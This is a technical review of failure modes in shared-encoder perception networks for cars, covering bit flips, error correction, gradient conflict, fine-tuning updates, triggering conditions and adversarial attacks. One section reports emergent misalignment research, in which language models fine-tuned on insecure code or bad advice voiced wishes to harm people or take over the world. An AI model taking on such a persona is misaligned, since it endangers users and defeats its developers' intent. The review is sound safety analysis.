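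The 5.2% for the language model is a rate per trial. At the error rate tested, a model of this size suffers something like 200,000 flips in a single trial, far more than radiation would cause. Most trials still left perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, close to normal. The collapses are more worrying, because Liu and Chen isolated the faults in some of those trials and found single flips that could reproduce the collapse alone, which they call single points of failure. In the cases they traced, the damaged weight multiplied an activation of about 6, while neighbouring activations stayed within about ±0.2, so an error in that weight had at least 30 times its usual effect.

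To turn such results into failures per hour, engineers also need to know how often bits flip. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites two estimates. The first is a 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ chance that a given bit of on-chip memory flips in a nanosecond. The second is a 10% chance of at least one flip in a month in a network with over 10 million parameters. For 10 million 32-bit weights, the first estimate works out at about one flip a month, roughly ten times the rate implied by the second.

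### Deliberately chosen bits

Other researchers search for the most damaging bits and flip those. Their results show what a single fault can do, but not how often a random fault will do it.

In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In bfloat16, flipping one chosen bit reduced every model's accuracy to zero on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and on SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative. Before the flip, the models had answered 53 to 77% of MMLU questions and 83 to 96% of SST-2 questions correctly. The researchers used 100 test examples and reported the best of three runs, so these are worst cases by design. In models with 8-bit integer weights, one flip sufficed in 11 of 14 cases when restricted to those weights, and in all 14 when it could also change the parameters that remain in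 floating point.

Average accuracy usually doesn't show whether a fault harmed every subject or only some. An average of zero is an exception, because the models must have failed in every subject sampled. Zero is also below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, which suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. However, the researchers searched for damaging bits separately on each benchmark, so their main results don't establish that the same bit flip destroyed both abilities.

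Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of one fault harming several tasks in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. They selected bits in three language models and flipped the same bits in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images and each contain one of those language models. The test had 300 questions from three datasets, one of which requires reading text in the image.

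With the most damaging of five selection methods, each of the 64 bits selected on Llama-2-7B at least halved the accuracy of the vision-language models built on it. For each model and dataset, at least 58 of these bits also made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions. At most six bits per dataset were exceptions, so for any one model, at least 46 bits must have had this effect on all three datasets. The tasks are more alike than pedestrian detection and sign reading, but this is still a clear case of a single fault in shared weights disabling several uses of a model.

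The models differ widely, though. The same selection method found no damaging bit in Gemma-2-2B, and the method that worked best on that model found three bits that halved its accuracy. A result for one foundation model is therefore weak evidence about another.

Deliberately chosen bit flips could also cross a memory partition. Hong and colleagues studied Rowhammer, a technique in which a program reads certain memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, even if it has no permission to write there. A compromised QM program could in principle damage an ASIL B encoder this way if the two share a memory chip. This would be a cascading failure despite a working partition, because a memory protection unit would not register a forbidden access.

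### Whether the heads fail together

Munir's experiment on the YOLOP network is the closest to the camera example. YOLOP has three heads, which detect objects, mark the drivable road surface and mark lane lines. Munir added random noise to groups of weights in one part of the network at a time, ran the damaged network on driving videos and compared its outputs with those of the undamaged network. An output counted as failed when the difference exceeded a limit, for example when the drivable areas marked by the two networks overlapped by less than 90%.

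Which outputs a fault damaged depended on where in the network it occurred. In the series shown in the table, all four faults in an early backbone layer pushed all three outputs beyond their limits, while faults in the lane-line head damaged only the lane-line output.

Munir doesn't report how often the three outputs failed together, but this can be reconstructed from the counts for each layer. All three failed in 17 of the 385 trials (4.4%), each time after a fault in the shared part of the network. If the outputs had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of such trials would be less than one. Whenever the drivable-area output failed, the other two did as well.

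This is good evidence that failures in a shared network are dependent, but poor evidence about failure rates in a car. The faults were noise on many weights rather than bit flips, the counts come from one video, and a changed output is not necessarily dangerous. The thesis's counts are also inconsistent, with 42 trials listed as having any failure but 73 as having too little lane-line overlap. The reconstruction doesn't use the lane-line overlap count, but it depends on the other counts being right.

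None of these experiments measures how often a random bit flip makes several heads of a driving network fail together. One that did could look like this:

1. Take a trained multi-task network in the number format it will use in the vehicle.
2. Flip one random bit at a time, in weights and in activations, and note whether it belongs to the encoder or to a head.
3. Run the same labelled images after each flip and record whether pedestrian detection failed, sign reading failed, both did or neither did. A failure should mean a violated requirement, such as a missed pedestrian within braking distance.
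4. Repeat everything with two separate networks for comparison.

The result would be the joint probability P(A and B), which engineers could compare with P(A) × P(B). If the true joint rate were 1%, 10,000 flips would estimate it to within about 0.2 percentage points. At 1,000 images per flip and 10 milliseconds per image, testing the shared network would take about 28 hours on one processor, so computing time is not a good reason to skip the measurement.

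### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data, commonly eight for every 64 data bits. When the processor reads the data, the memory controller recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If a single bit has flipped, the differences identify it and the controller corrects it. The controller can detect two flipped bits in the same group but can't correct them, and with three or more it may miss the error or "correct" the wrong bit.

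Protected memory prevents every failure from a single flip, since the network never receives the wrong value. Two independent flips are very unlikely to land in the same 64-bit group. Ten million 32-bit weights fill five million of these groups, so a second flip has a one in five million chance of landing in the same group as the first. Rowhammer and particles that flip several neighbouring cells at once are more realistic threats.

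The larger gap is incomplete coverage. According to Geissler and colleagues, designers often protect only selected memory blocks because the protection takes chip area and computation. The protection also doesn't catch arithmetic errors. If a multiplier produces a wrong activation, the memory stores it with check bits that match the wrong value.

Developers can add protection with less overhead in software. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes a method for vision transformers that uses the least significant bit of each weight as a parity bit, which reveals any odd number of flips in that weight but misses an even number. The software sets a weight to zero when it detects an error. The method needs no extra memory, and the paper reports that accuracy stays above 85% when two bits in 100,000 are wrong.

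### Activation range limits

Range supervision acts on the effects of a fault, so it can catch an error whether it began in a weight, an activation or a multiplier. Developers run the undamaged network on a large set of images and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. They then add a check after each layer to replace any value outside its range. This requires no retraining and only a few extra operations.

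It is not obvious what should replace the bad value. Suppose h1 normally lies between 0 and 1, and a flip raises it to 1.4 × 10³⁸. Cutting it back to 1 gives a pedestrian score of at least 1, so the camera still reports pedestrians on an empty road. Setting it to zero lowers the score in the example to 0.6, so the camera misses the pedestrian. Both repairs fail with only two numbers, but Geissler and colleagues found that zero was generally the better choice in networks with hundreds of values per layer.

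The best methods reduced misclassifications from weight faults more than 50-fold and those from activation faults more than 38-fold. Detection was also reliable, since a fault caused a misclassification in at most about two in 10,000 images when all activations stayed within their limits. In a repeat of the test on traffic-camera images, flipped activations most often made the network label a road user as background, which is the most dangerous kind of error for a pedestrian detector. The best methods prevented more than 91% of the most frequent dangerous confusions from activation faults and over 99% of those from weight faults.

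An older method builds a limit on activations into the network. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with ReLU6, which never outputs more than 6, and the share of vulnerable weights in one classifier fell from 47% to 3%. Changing the activation function often means retraining the network from scratch.

Range limits miss every error that stays within the range. This hardly matters in 32-bit floating point, where the dangerous bit flips produce enormous values, but it probably matters more in 8-bit networks. It also matters in large language models, where a layer might normally contain one activation of 6 and many below 0.2. A single limit for the whole layer has to allow 6 everywhere, so a small activation can become 30 times too large without exceeding it. Separate limits for each activation would help.

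Liu and Chen instead mathematically rotate the activations and weights, which spreads the large value over many others. In tests of 1,000 trials with random flips, they observed no collapse in any protected model. The rotation slowed prompt processing by 5 to 14%.

### How tractable hardware faults are

The claim that these measures make hardware faults the most tractable part of the whole problem is largely right for stored weights. Unlike h, a stored weight has an exact specification, because the developers know every bit they released. The computer can therefore check the weights without interpreting the image. The example's 10 million weights take up 40 megabytes, and a checksum over them takes milliseconds. For large language models, however, Karamat and colleagues consider a full comparison with a stored copy often impractical, because storage and network connections are too slow.

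Faults in activations are harder to detect than faults in weights, because activations have no stored reference to compare against. Range limits catch large errors, but catching the rest requires duplicated computation or external plausibility checks.

A rough calculation shows that whether range limits alone are enough depends on the assumed flip rate. Suppose the weights suffer one flip every 730 hours (about a month), and 2% of flips cause a lasting failure, as the image classifier results suggest. That makes about 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which a 50-fold reduction through range limits would lower to about 5 × 10⁻⁷. ISO 26262 recommends a target below 10⁻⁷ per hour for random hardware failures that violate an ASIL B safety goal, so range limits alone would not be enough. With the lower of the two flip rates that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite, the failure rate would be about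 5 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the target. Error-correcting memory makes this uncertainty much less important, because it corrects nearly all single flips before the network uses the weights.

The measured reductions come from single-task networks, so they don't show how often two heads would still fail together after protection. That rate is necessary for any safety argument that counts one head as a backup for another. Error correction and checksums only check whether the weights match the released ones, so they can't detect errors introduced in training.

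## Training and updates that change several functions at once

When developers train the shared encoder for one function, they also change what the other function receives from it. Training that improves sign reading can therefore make pedestrian detection worse, even if nobody edited the pedestrian head.

### How a step for one function changes the other

Training changes the weights in many small steps. For each step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Let θ be the weights of the shared encoder, η the step size, and g_A and g_B the gradients of the pedestrian loss and the sign loss with respect to θ:

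```
L     = Σ λ_c L_c = λ_A L_A + λ_B L_B
θ_new = θ − η (λ_A g_A + λ_B g_B)
```

For a small step, the change in a loss is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the step (multiply the entries pairwise and add up the results). This gives the effect on pedestrian detection:

```
step for signs only:  ΔL_A ≈ −η λ_B (g_A · g_B)
joint step:           ΔL_A ≈ −η (λ_A |g_A|² + λ_B (g_A · g_B))
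```

When g_A · g_B is negative, a step for the sign reader alone raises the pedestrian loss, and a step for the pedestrian loss alone raises the sign reader's loss. Researchers call such gradients conflicting. In a joint step, the term |g_A|² lowers the pedestrian loss, so that loss rises only if g_A · g_B is negative and larger in magnitude than |g_A|².

The two-number example shows both cases. Suppose the encoder computes h1 = 0.8 w1 and h2 = 0.6 w2, and both weights are 0.5. Then h is (0.4, 0.3) as before, the pedestrian score is 1.0 and the sign score is 0.5. The training image contains a pedestrian but no sign, and the labels call for scores of 1.5 and 0. If each loss is half the squared error, the gradients are g_A = (−0.4, −0.6) and g_B = (0.8, −0.3). Their inner product is −0.32 + 0.18 = −0.14, so they conflict. With a step size of 0.1, one step has these effects:

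| Step | w1, w2 | Pedestrian loss | Sign loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Signs only | 0.42, 0.53 | 0.139 | 0.063 |
| Joint, equal weighting | 0.46, 0.59 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Joint, sign loss weighted five times as heavily | 0.14, 0.71 | 0.144 | 0.020 |

The joint step with equal weighting improves both functions despite the conflict. To first order, pedestrian detection starts to get worse once the sign loss is weighted more than 3.7 times as heavily as the pedestrian loss. The choice of λ therefore affects safety, although it may look like routine tuning. The orthogonal head weights, (1, 2) and (2, −1), don't prevent the conflict, because the gradients also depend on the encoder's inputs.

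### Gradient conflict in real networks

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflict between gradients is not harmful in itself, since the summed gradient still points towards a lower total loss. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature, meaning that its slope changes quickly. A step then tends to help the dominant task less than the gradient predicts and to hurt the other task more.

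Their remedy, gradient surgery, applies only when two gradients conflict. It removes from each gradient the component that points against the other:

```
g_A' = g_A − ((g_A · g_B) / |g_B|²) g_B       (and the same for g_B)
```

With two tasks, the resulting step raises neither loss to first order. This guarantee applies only to the images in the current training batch, so it doesn't cover a child in any other image. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that the method works well only if it processes the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

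Gradient surgery still worked well in practice. With it, one network learned all ten simulated robot-arm tasks, while shared networks with ordinary training learned fewer than half. On an image dataset split into 20 classification tasks, a single network with gradient surgery reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independently trained networks.

### When joint training helps and when it hurts

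Negative transfer occurs when a network performs worse on a task after joint training than after training on that task alone. Whether it occurs depends partly on what "alone" means, as Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) show in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*. They trained a network for every possible combination of five tasks, such as labelling objects and estimating depth, using about 3.9 million training images of building interiors.

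A small network trained jointly on all five tasks had a 19% higher total loss than five separate networks of the same size, which together need about five times the computation. When the researchers shrank the separate networks to match the shared network's total computation, the shared network did 0.3% better, and networks trained on four tasks did 4.9% better. With a larger encoder, networks trained on pairs of tasks did 13.5% better on average than separate half-size networks.

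These averages hide large differences between tasks. In the small network, training object labelling and edge detection together improved object labelling by 3% but made edge detection 35% worse. The effects of one task on another in the small network also had almost no correlation (0.08) with those in the larger one. A supplier who has shown that sign reading helps pedestrian detection in one encoder would therefore have to show it again for the next one.

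In driving networks, the measured losses are often modest. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RMT-PPAD* that YOLOP's developers found joint training worse than single-task training on every measure except detection recall, the share of real objects found. YOLOP is the network in Munir's fault experiments. In *Radar-Camera BEV Multi-Task Learning with Cross-Task Attention Bridge* (2026), a jointly trained detector scored 55.7 on a combined detection measure, compared with 56.8 for the single-task model. Extra tasks can also help. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that mapping and segmentation heads can make shared representations more robust when objects are partly hidden.

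A small average loss is not reassuring to a safety engineer until it is clear which pedestrians account for it. YOLOP's better recall might even help emergency braking, where missing a pedestrian matters more than outlining one imprecisely.

Gradient conflict doesn't explain every case of negative transfer. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports that joint training harmed hardness predictions even though the gradients for hardness and electrical resistivity were almost exactly orthogonal on average. Hardness predictions became clearly worse when the number of resistivity samples increased from 5,000 to 25,000. Conflict can also fade, as in *TRINITY* (2026), a study of video highlights in which the gradients of three tasks conflicted early in training and then became nearly orthogonal.

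Researchers also disagree about what measured conflict means. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) claims that it reveals how tasks are related only if their training examples overlap by at least about 30%. If pedestrian and sign labels come from different recordings, a conflict may reflect different cameras or roads instead. The cause matters when deciding which tasks to group, but a step along g_B still raises L_A whenever the inner product is negative.

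### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Joint training at least keeps the pedestrian loss in the total. If developers later fine-tune the network (train it further on new data) with only sign images, the total no longer includes that loss, and the network can lose some of its ability to detect pedestrians. Researchers call this forgetting.

Checking for gradient conflict gives little warning here, because a well-trained detector has a pedestrian gradient close to zero. Suppose the target pedestrian score in the example were exactly 1.0, matching the detector's output. The pedestrian gradient would be zero, and so would its inner product with any other gradient. Yet if developers trained on the sign label alone until the sign error disappeared, the pedestrian score would fall from 1.0 to 0.90. The detector would still report this pedestrian, since the threshold is 0.6, but it would miss one whose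 score fell by the same amount from 0.65.

Language models can partly lose behaviour learned in earlier training even when the new data are harmless and do not contradict it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite an experiment by Rim and colleagues in which benign fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51%, and report some loss of alignment in their own models after training on secure code.

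### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment* by Betley and colleagues (2025) describes the best-known case of a narrow update with broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

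According to Schreiber and Goldstein, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original researchers had selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, but 6% were misaligned on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the effect occurs, but it is still far too high for an update meant only to change how the model writes code.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained each open model on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, one model's secure version wrote about ending the friendship, while its insecure version described an attack with a gun.

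The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but it appeared with both seeds in only two of the twelve open models. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping earlier avoided it while the model retained at least 90% of what it had learned about the task.

These limits don't carry over to other training data. When the same researchers trained on reckless medical advice, all twelve models became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this at that level of task performance. Small size doesn't reliably protect a model either. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

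The difference is probably because advice resembles the test questions more than code does. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relation is probably weaker for single prompts. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice, or the reverse, roughly halved the effect.

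If this holds more widely, developers could use the distance to decide what to test first. They could not use it to decide what to skip, because distant prompts were still affected, though less.

Both the cause and the measurement remain contested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rates depend substantially on the judge and the threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

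It is also unclear how well developers can repair an affected model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in several fields, using correct code and good advice as controls, and suppressed it fully with 200 harmless examples. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that an apparently quick and lasting repair depended largely on the good answers being longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

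Prevention looks more promising than repair. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. The equivalent for the camera is to keep pedestrian images in the training data for every sign update. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three mitigations lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour, but certain contexts, some entirely benign, still triggered it.

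These percentages are directly relevant to a foundation model that handles several vehicle functions. They can't be used to estimate how often a camera network misses pedestrians, because a camera network doesn't express opinions about humanity. For the camera network, the experiments mainly undermine the argument that an update is harmless to a function that doesn't appear in the update's training data.

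### What an update does to the safety evidence

If an update for the sign reader changes the encoder F, it changes h = F(x) for almost every image. The pedestrian head keeps its weights, but training fitted those weights to the old h. Earlier test results apply only to the old network, so the developers have to renew the ASIL B evidence for pedestrian detection even though no pedestrian requirement has changed.

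Schuler and colleagues apply Sculley and colleagues' phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything" to this problem. They argue from the architecture and don't measure the effect. The phrase fits an unrestricted update of shared weights, but developers can restrict an update so that some outputs provably stay the same.

**Frozen encoder.** The developers fix F and train only the sign head. If F, the pedestrian head and everything else on the path to the pedestrian output stay identical, the pedestrian output stays identical for every possible image, tested or not. An assessor can check that these parts are unchanged by comparing the stored weights and program versions. Some networks normalise their activations using running averages, which training software may update even when the weights are frozen. Recompiling the network or converting it to another number format can also change the results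 slightly.

Freezing F limits what the heads can learn. If F discards the detail that distinguishes a new type of sign, no sign head can recover it. How much accuracy is lost depends on the case, and driving studies don't always measure it. In *An Exploratory Study of Frequency-Aware Task Weighting for YOLOv8-Based Unified Driving Perception*, Nie, Zhou and Gu (2026) planned to freeze part of the encoder and later all of it, but in every run, the version they selected for evaluation came from before the first freeze.

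**Separate adapters.** An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation, a common form, replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, the smallest version adds 2,000 weights to the existing million.

An adapter leaves the pedestrian output unchanged if the network uses it only to compute the sign output. An adapter that is active for every input can change the pedestrian output even when the original weights are frozen. Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a frozen language model by training only adapters. In one setting they used a single adapter of the smallest kind, so changing few parameters does not guarantee a small effect.

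A private adapter inside the encoder adds computing time because the rest of the encoder has to run twice, once with the adapter and once without. If the encoder takes 20 milliseconds and each head takes 2, an adapter at the start of the encoder raises the total for two functions from 24 to about 44 milliseconds, which removes most of the time saved by sharing. With an adapter three quarters of the way through, the total is about 29 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues place the adapters in RMT-PPAD between the encoder and the decoders, which avoids a second pass through the encoder. But they train everything jointly to reduce negative transfer, so the design provides containment only if developers also freeze the encoder.

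If F has to change, developers can run a full regression test, which repeats all the tests of pedestrian detection on the updated network. This permits any kind of update, but the guarantee is statistical and covers only conditions like those in the tests. If the updated network detects all of 30,000 independently chosen pedestrians that the old network detected, the true rate of new misses is below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Thirty frames of the same pedestrian from one second of video don't count as thirty independent cases.

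Developers should compare the old and new networks pedestrian by pedestrian. If an update misses 100 pedestrians that the old network detected and detects 100 that it missed, the detection rate stays the same, but the newly missed pedestrians may all be children at dusk. Developers also need more than one measure. Schreiber and Goldstein found a loss of alignment or truthfulness in 15 training runs, but only five of those runs showed both, so a test of one would often have missed the other. Reusing the same images to choose among many candidate updates also weakens the result, because the chosen update may suit only those images.

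| Measure | What it guarantees for pedestrian detection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | Identical output for every image, if the rest of the path is also unchanged | The sign head has to work with the existing representation |
| Adapter used only for signs | The same | Part of the encoder may have to run twice |
| Adapter active for every input | Nothing | Full regression testing is still necessary |
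| Full regression testing | A limit on new failures under the tested conditions | Large independent test sets for every update |

Freezing the encoder also preserves its existing errors. If an error in F makes the camera miss pedestrians whenever the sun is low, the camera will still miss them after every sign update. Correcting the error means retraining F and then re-examining the evidence for every function that uses it.

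## Input-triggered errors that reach several outputs

A camera-based network can miss pedestrians whenever the sun is low, even though its hardware is intact and its weights have not changed since release. The encoder runs as trained but computes a wrong h for these images, so several outputs can be wrong at once.

### Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies

A second automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise in a system without faults. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, apply its chain of cause and effect to neural networks. For the camera, the chain could look like this:

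```
triggering condition        low sun
  -> functional insufficiency   F loses outlines when contrast is low
  -> output insufficiency       pedestrian missing from the output
  -> hazardous behaviour        car does not brake
```

The functional insufficiency is a permanent weakness of the network, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes it. A wrong output does not always lead to unsafe behavior. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a car's network encounters a road sign that requires drivers to stop but was missing from its training data. If the network misclassifies it as another sign that requires stopping, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

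In a shared network, one insufficiency in F can cause several output insufficiencies. In the two-number example, where F halves two earlier values to get h, the score thresholds were 0.6 for pedestrians and 0.3 for signs. Suppose an image contains both a pedestrian and a sign, and glare weakens the earlier values:

| Image | Earlier values | h | Pedestrian score | Sign score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
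| Clear | 0.8, 0.6 | (0.40, 0.30) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both values halved | 0.4, 0.3 | (0.20, 0.15) | 0.5 (missed) | 0.25 (missed) |
| First value weak | 0.3, 0.6 | (0.15, 0.30) | 0.75 | 0 (missed) |
| Second value weak | 0.8, 0.1 | (0.40, 0.05) | 0.5 (missed) | 0.75 |

The weights are the same in every row, so the image alone determines which functions fail. Checksums and range limits don't help, because the weights are correct and every value is within its normal range.

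Safety analyses don't necessarily cover such joint failures. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) analyse the hazards of a perception module that detects objects, recognises traffic signs and segments images (assigns each pixel to a category). They treat the module as a single item and list one hazard for each of five limitations of neural networks. The list does not include two outputs failing on the same image. Developers who want to count one output as a backup for another would have to add an analysis of such failures.

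No list can cover every possible trigger. Abrecht and colleagues describe the variety of traffic as practically infinite, while any dataset is finite. They add that very different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output and need different remedies, so knowing that the camera misses pedestrians in low sun is little help in predicting whether it misses them in fog.

A joint failure on a difficult image doesn't prove that the shared encoder caused it, because low sun, for example, could also make two separate networks fail.

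### Deciding that something is there and deciding what it is

Pedestrian detection itself involves deciding whether something is there and deciding what it is. Common object detectors couple these two tasks, so a classification error can suppress a correct detection. Many detectors multiply an existence score by the score of the most likely class and discard everything below a threshold. Suppose the existence score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. If the network gives "pedestrian" a class score of 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the detection is kept. If the class scores are spread across pedestrian, cyclist and post, and the highest is 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the detector reports nothing, even though the existence score is still 0.9.

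Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, argue that avoiding a collision requires only the first decision. Let x_t be the car's position at time t and O_1 to O_M the areas that the obstacles occupy. The car avoids a collision if it stays outside each of these areas, which is the same as staying outside their union:

```
x_t not in O_1, x_t not in O_2, ..., x_t not in O_M
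        is equivalent to
x_t not in (O_1 ∪ O_2 ∪ ... ∪ O_M)
```

The second line doesn't distinguish between obstacles, so the car doesn't need to know which area belongs to a child and which to a parked van. It needs to know the distance to each obstacle, within a known error, and which part of the road the obstacle blocks. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake too early, while overestimating it can cause a collision. The researchers use this reduced requirement to justify adding a simpler, analysable lidar detector as a safety layer next to the neural network.

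The equivalence is correct, but the obstacles can move, and class helps to predict where they will go. The researchers acknowledge that classification supports tracking and planning manoeuvres. Without it, the car can still avoid the collision, but only by assuming the worst plausible movement for every object, which causes needless braking. At 50 km/h and with braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 1.7 seconds to stop. An object moving at 2 m/s covers 3.5 metres in that time, so a car that can't tell a post from a pedestrian would have to brake for posts well outside its lane.

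Bansal and colleagues support their focus on existence with four fatal crashes for which investigation reports were available. In three of them, the automated system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash attenuator (a barrier that absorbs impacts). In the fourth, which is the best-known example of a fatal class error, a test vehicle with Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes this crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

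According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*, the radar detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the impact. The software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and she was not near one. For the next five seconds, it alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted she would continue along the neighbouring lane.

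*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) says that the changing classification led the system to ignore the pedestrian's existence. This is slightly too simple, because the sensors had detected her and the wrong class led to a wrong predicted path. The crash is good evidence that a class error can make a detection useless, but not that it prevents the detection. The class also affected the predicted path partly through explicit rules, which developers can change without touching a neural network. Uber told investigators that, by its own assessment, its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

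Under ISO 26262, this coupling can be more serious than a shared encoder. If the existence function is rated ASIL B and the class function QM, a class error that suppresses a detection is a cascading failure from the lower level to the higher. Developers can remove this path by having the emergency brake use only the existence score, although both scores would still depend on the same h.

### Perturbing one task and measuring the others

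Researchers can test how strongly tasks are coupled by using adversarial inputs, which are images with small changes chosen to make a network fail. If changes aimed at one task also cause errors in the others, the tasks are coupled on those images. The method finds unusually harmful changes, so it doesn't measure how often errors occur in normal driving.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Sobh, Hamed and colleagues describe the experiment closest to the camera example. Their network has one encoder and four decoders, which estimate distances, segment the image, find moving objects and detect objects such as pedestrians and traffic signs. They trained it on WoodScape, a dataset of fisheye images from cars, and perturbed 100 test images to attack one task at a time. The table shows the relative change in each performance measure when they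 had full access to the network and aimed for any wrong output. The last row shows the effect of slight blurring without an attack.

| Task under attack | Segmentation | Motion | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −14.0% | −3.1% | −13.4% |
| Segmentation | −86.8% | −5.0% | −37.6% |
| Motion | −11.1% | −25.9% | −18.9% |
| Object detection | −5.1% | −2.1% | −39.8% |
| None (blurred image) | −4.4% | −2.6% | −34.3% |

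The coupling is asymmetric. Attacking segmentation harmed object detection almost as much as attacking detection itself did, while attacking detection barely affected segmentation. The motion task was least affected by attacks on other tasks. Sobh and colleagues attribute this to the task's use of two consecutive frames, only one of which they perturbed.

The effect also depends on the goal of the attack. Perturbations designed only to make the distances wrong caused a 13.4% loss in object detection, while those designed to make near objects appear far away caused a 38.9% loss. Both attacks targeted the same task in the same network.

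Blurring the images alone reduced detection by 34.3%, close to the 37.6%, so this detector may be sensitive to almost any change in the image. The study also did not compare the shared network with separate ones, and the researchers note that perturbations made for one network often work on another. It is therefore uncertain how much of the damage to other tasks is due to the shared encoder.

The blur result may be the most useful for safety engineers, because a dirty or badly focused lens can blur images during driving. Detection lost a third of its performance on the blurred images, while segmentation lost only 4.4% on the same images. A monitor that used segmentation quality to check the encoder would have shown little change.

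*Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports wider damage on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The network segments objects, segments their parts, and estimates disparity, the shift between two cameras' images that indicates distance. An ordinary attack on disparity, which changed no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, lowered the object segmentation score from 54.2 to 25.8 and the part segmentation score from 51.8 to 26.7. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, ordinary attacks on any one of three tasks also damaged the other two.

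### When several tasks make a network more robust

Sharing an encoder can also make each task harder to disturb. Mao and colleagues trained networks on pairs of 11 tasks from Taskonomy, another dataset of indoor scenes, and compared each with a network trained on the main task alone. Under attacks on the main task, the two-task network did better in 90 of 110 cases, with an average relative improvement of 10.23%. On unperturbed images, it did better in 70 cases.

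The effect of adding a second task depended heavily on which task was added. Adding segmentation improved one measure of depth under attack by 59%, while adding a task that predicts shading worsened another depth measure by 17%. On Cityscapes, a strong attack reduced the single-task network's segmentation score from 48.6 to about 10. Adding a second task improved the score under attack by about 1.2 points, which still left the network far from usable.

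Mao and colleagues also explain mathematically why it is hard to disturb many tasks at once. They measure vulnerability by how much a small perturbation can change the average loss over M tasks. The gradients here are with respect to the image, not the weights. If all tasks' gradients have the same typical size and the same correlation ρ with one another, their formula simplifies to:

```
vulnerability  ∝  √( (1 + (M − 1) ρ) / M )
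```

This value is 1 for one task. For two uncorrelated tasks it is 0.71, because a perturbation that harms one does not usually harm the other. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the value is 0.87 for two tasks and never falls below 0.71, however many tasks are added. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, adding more does not lower the value.

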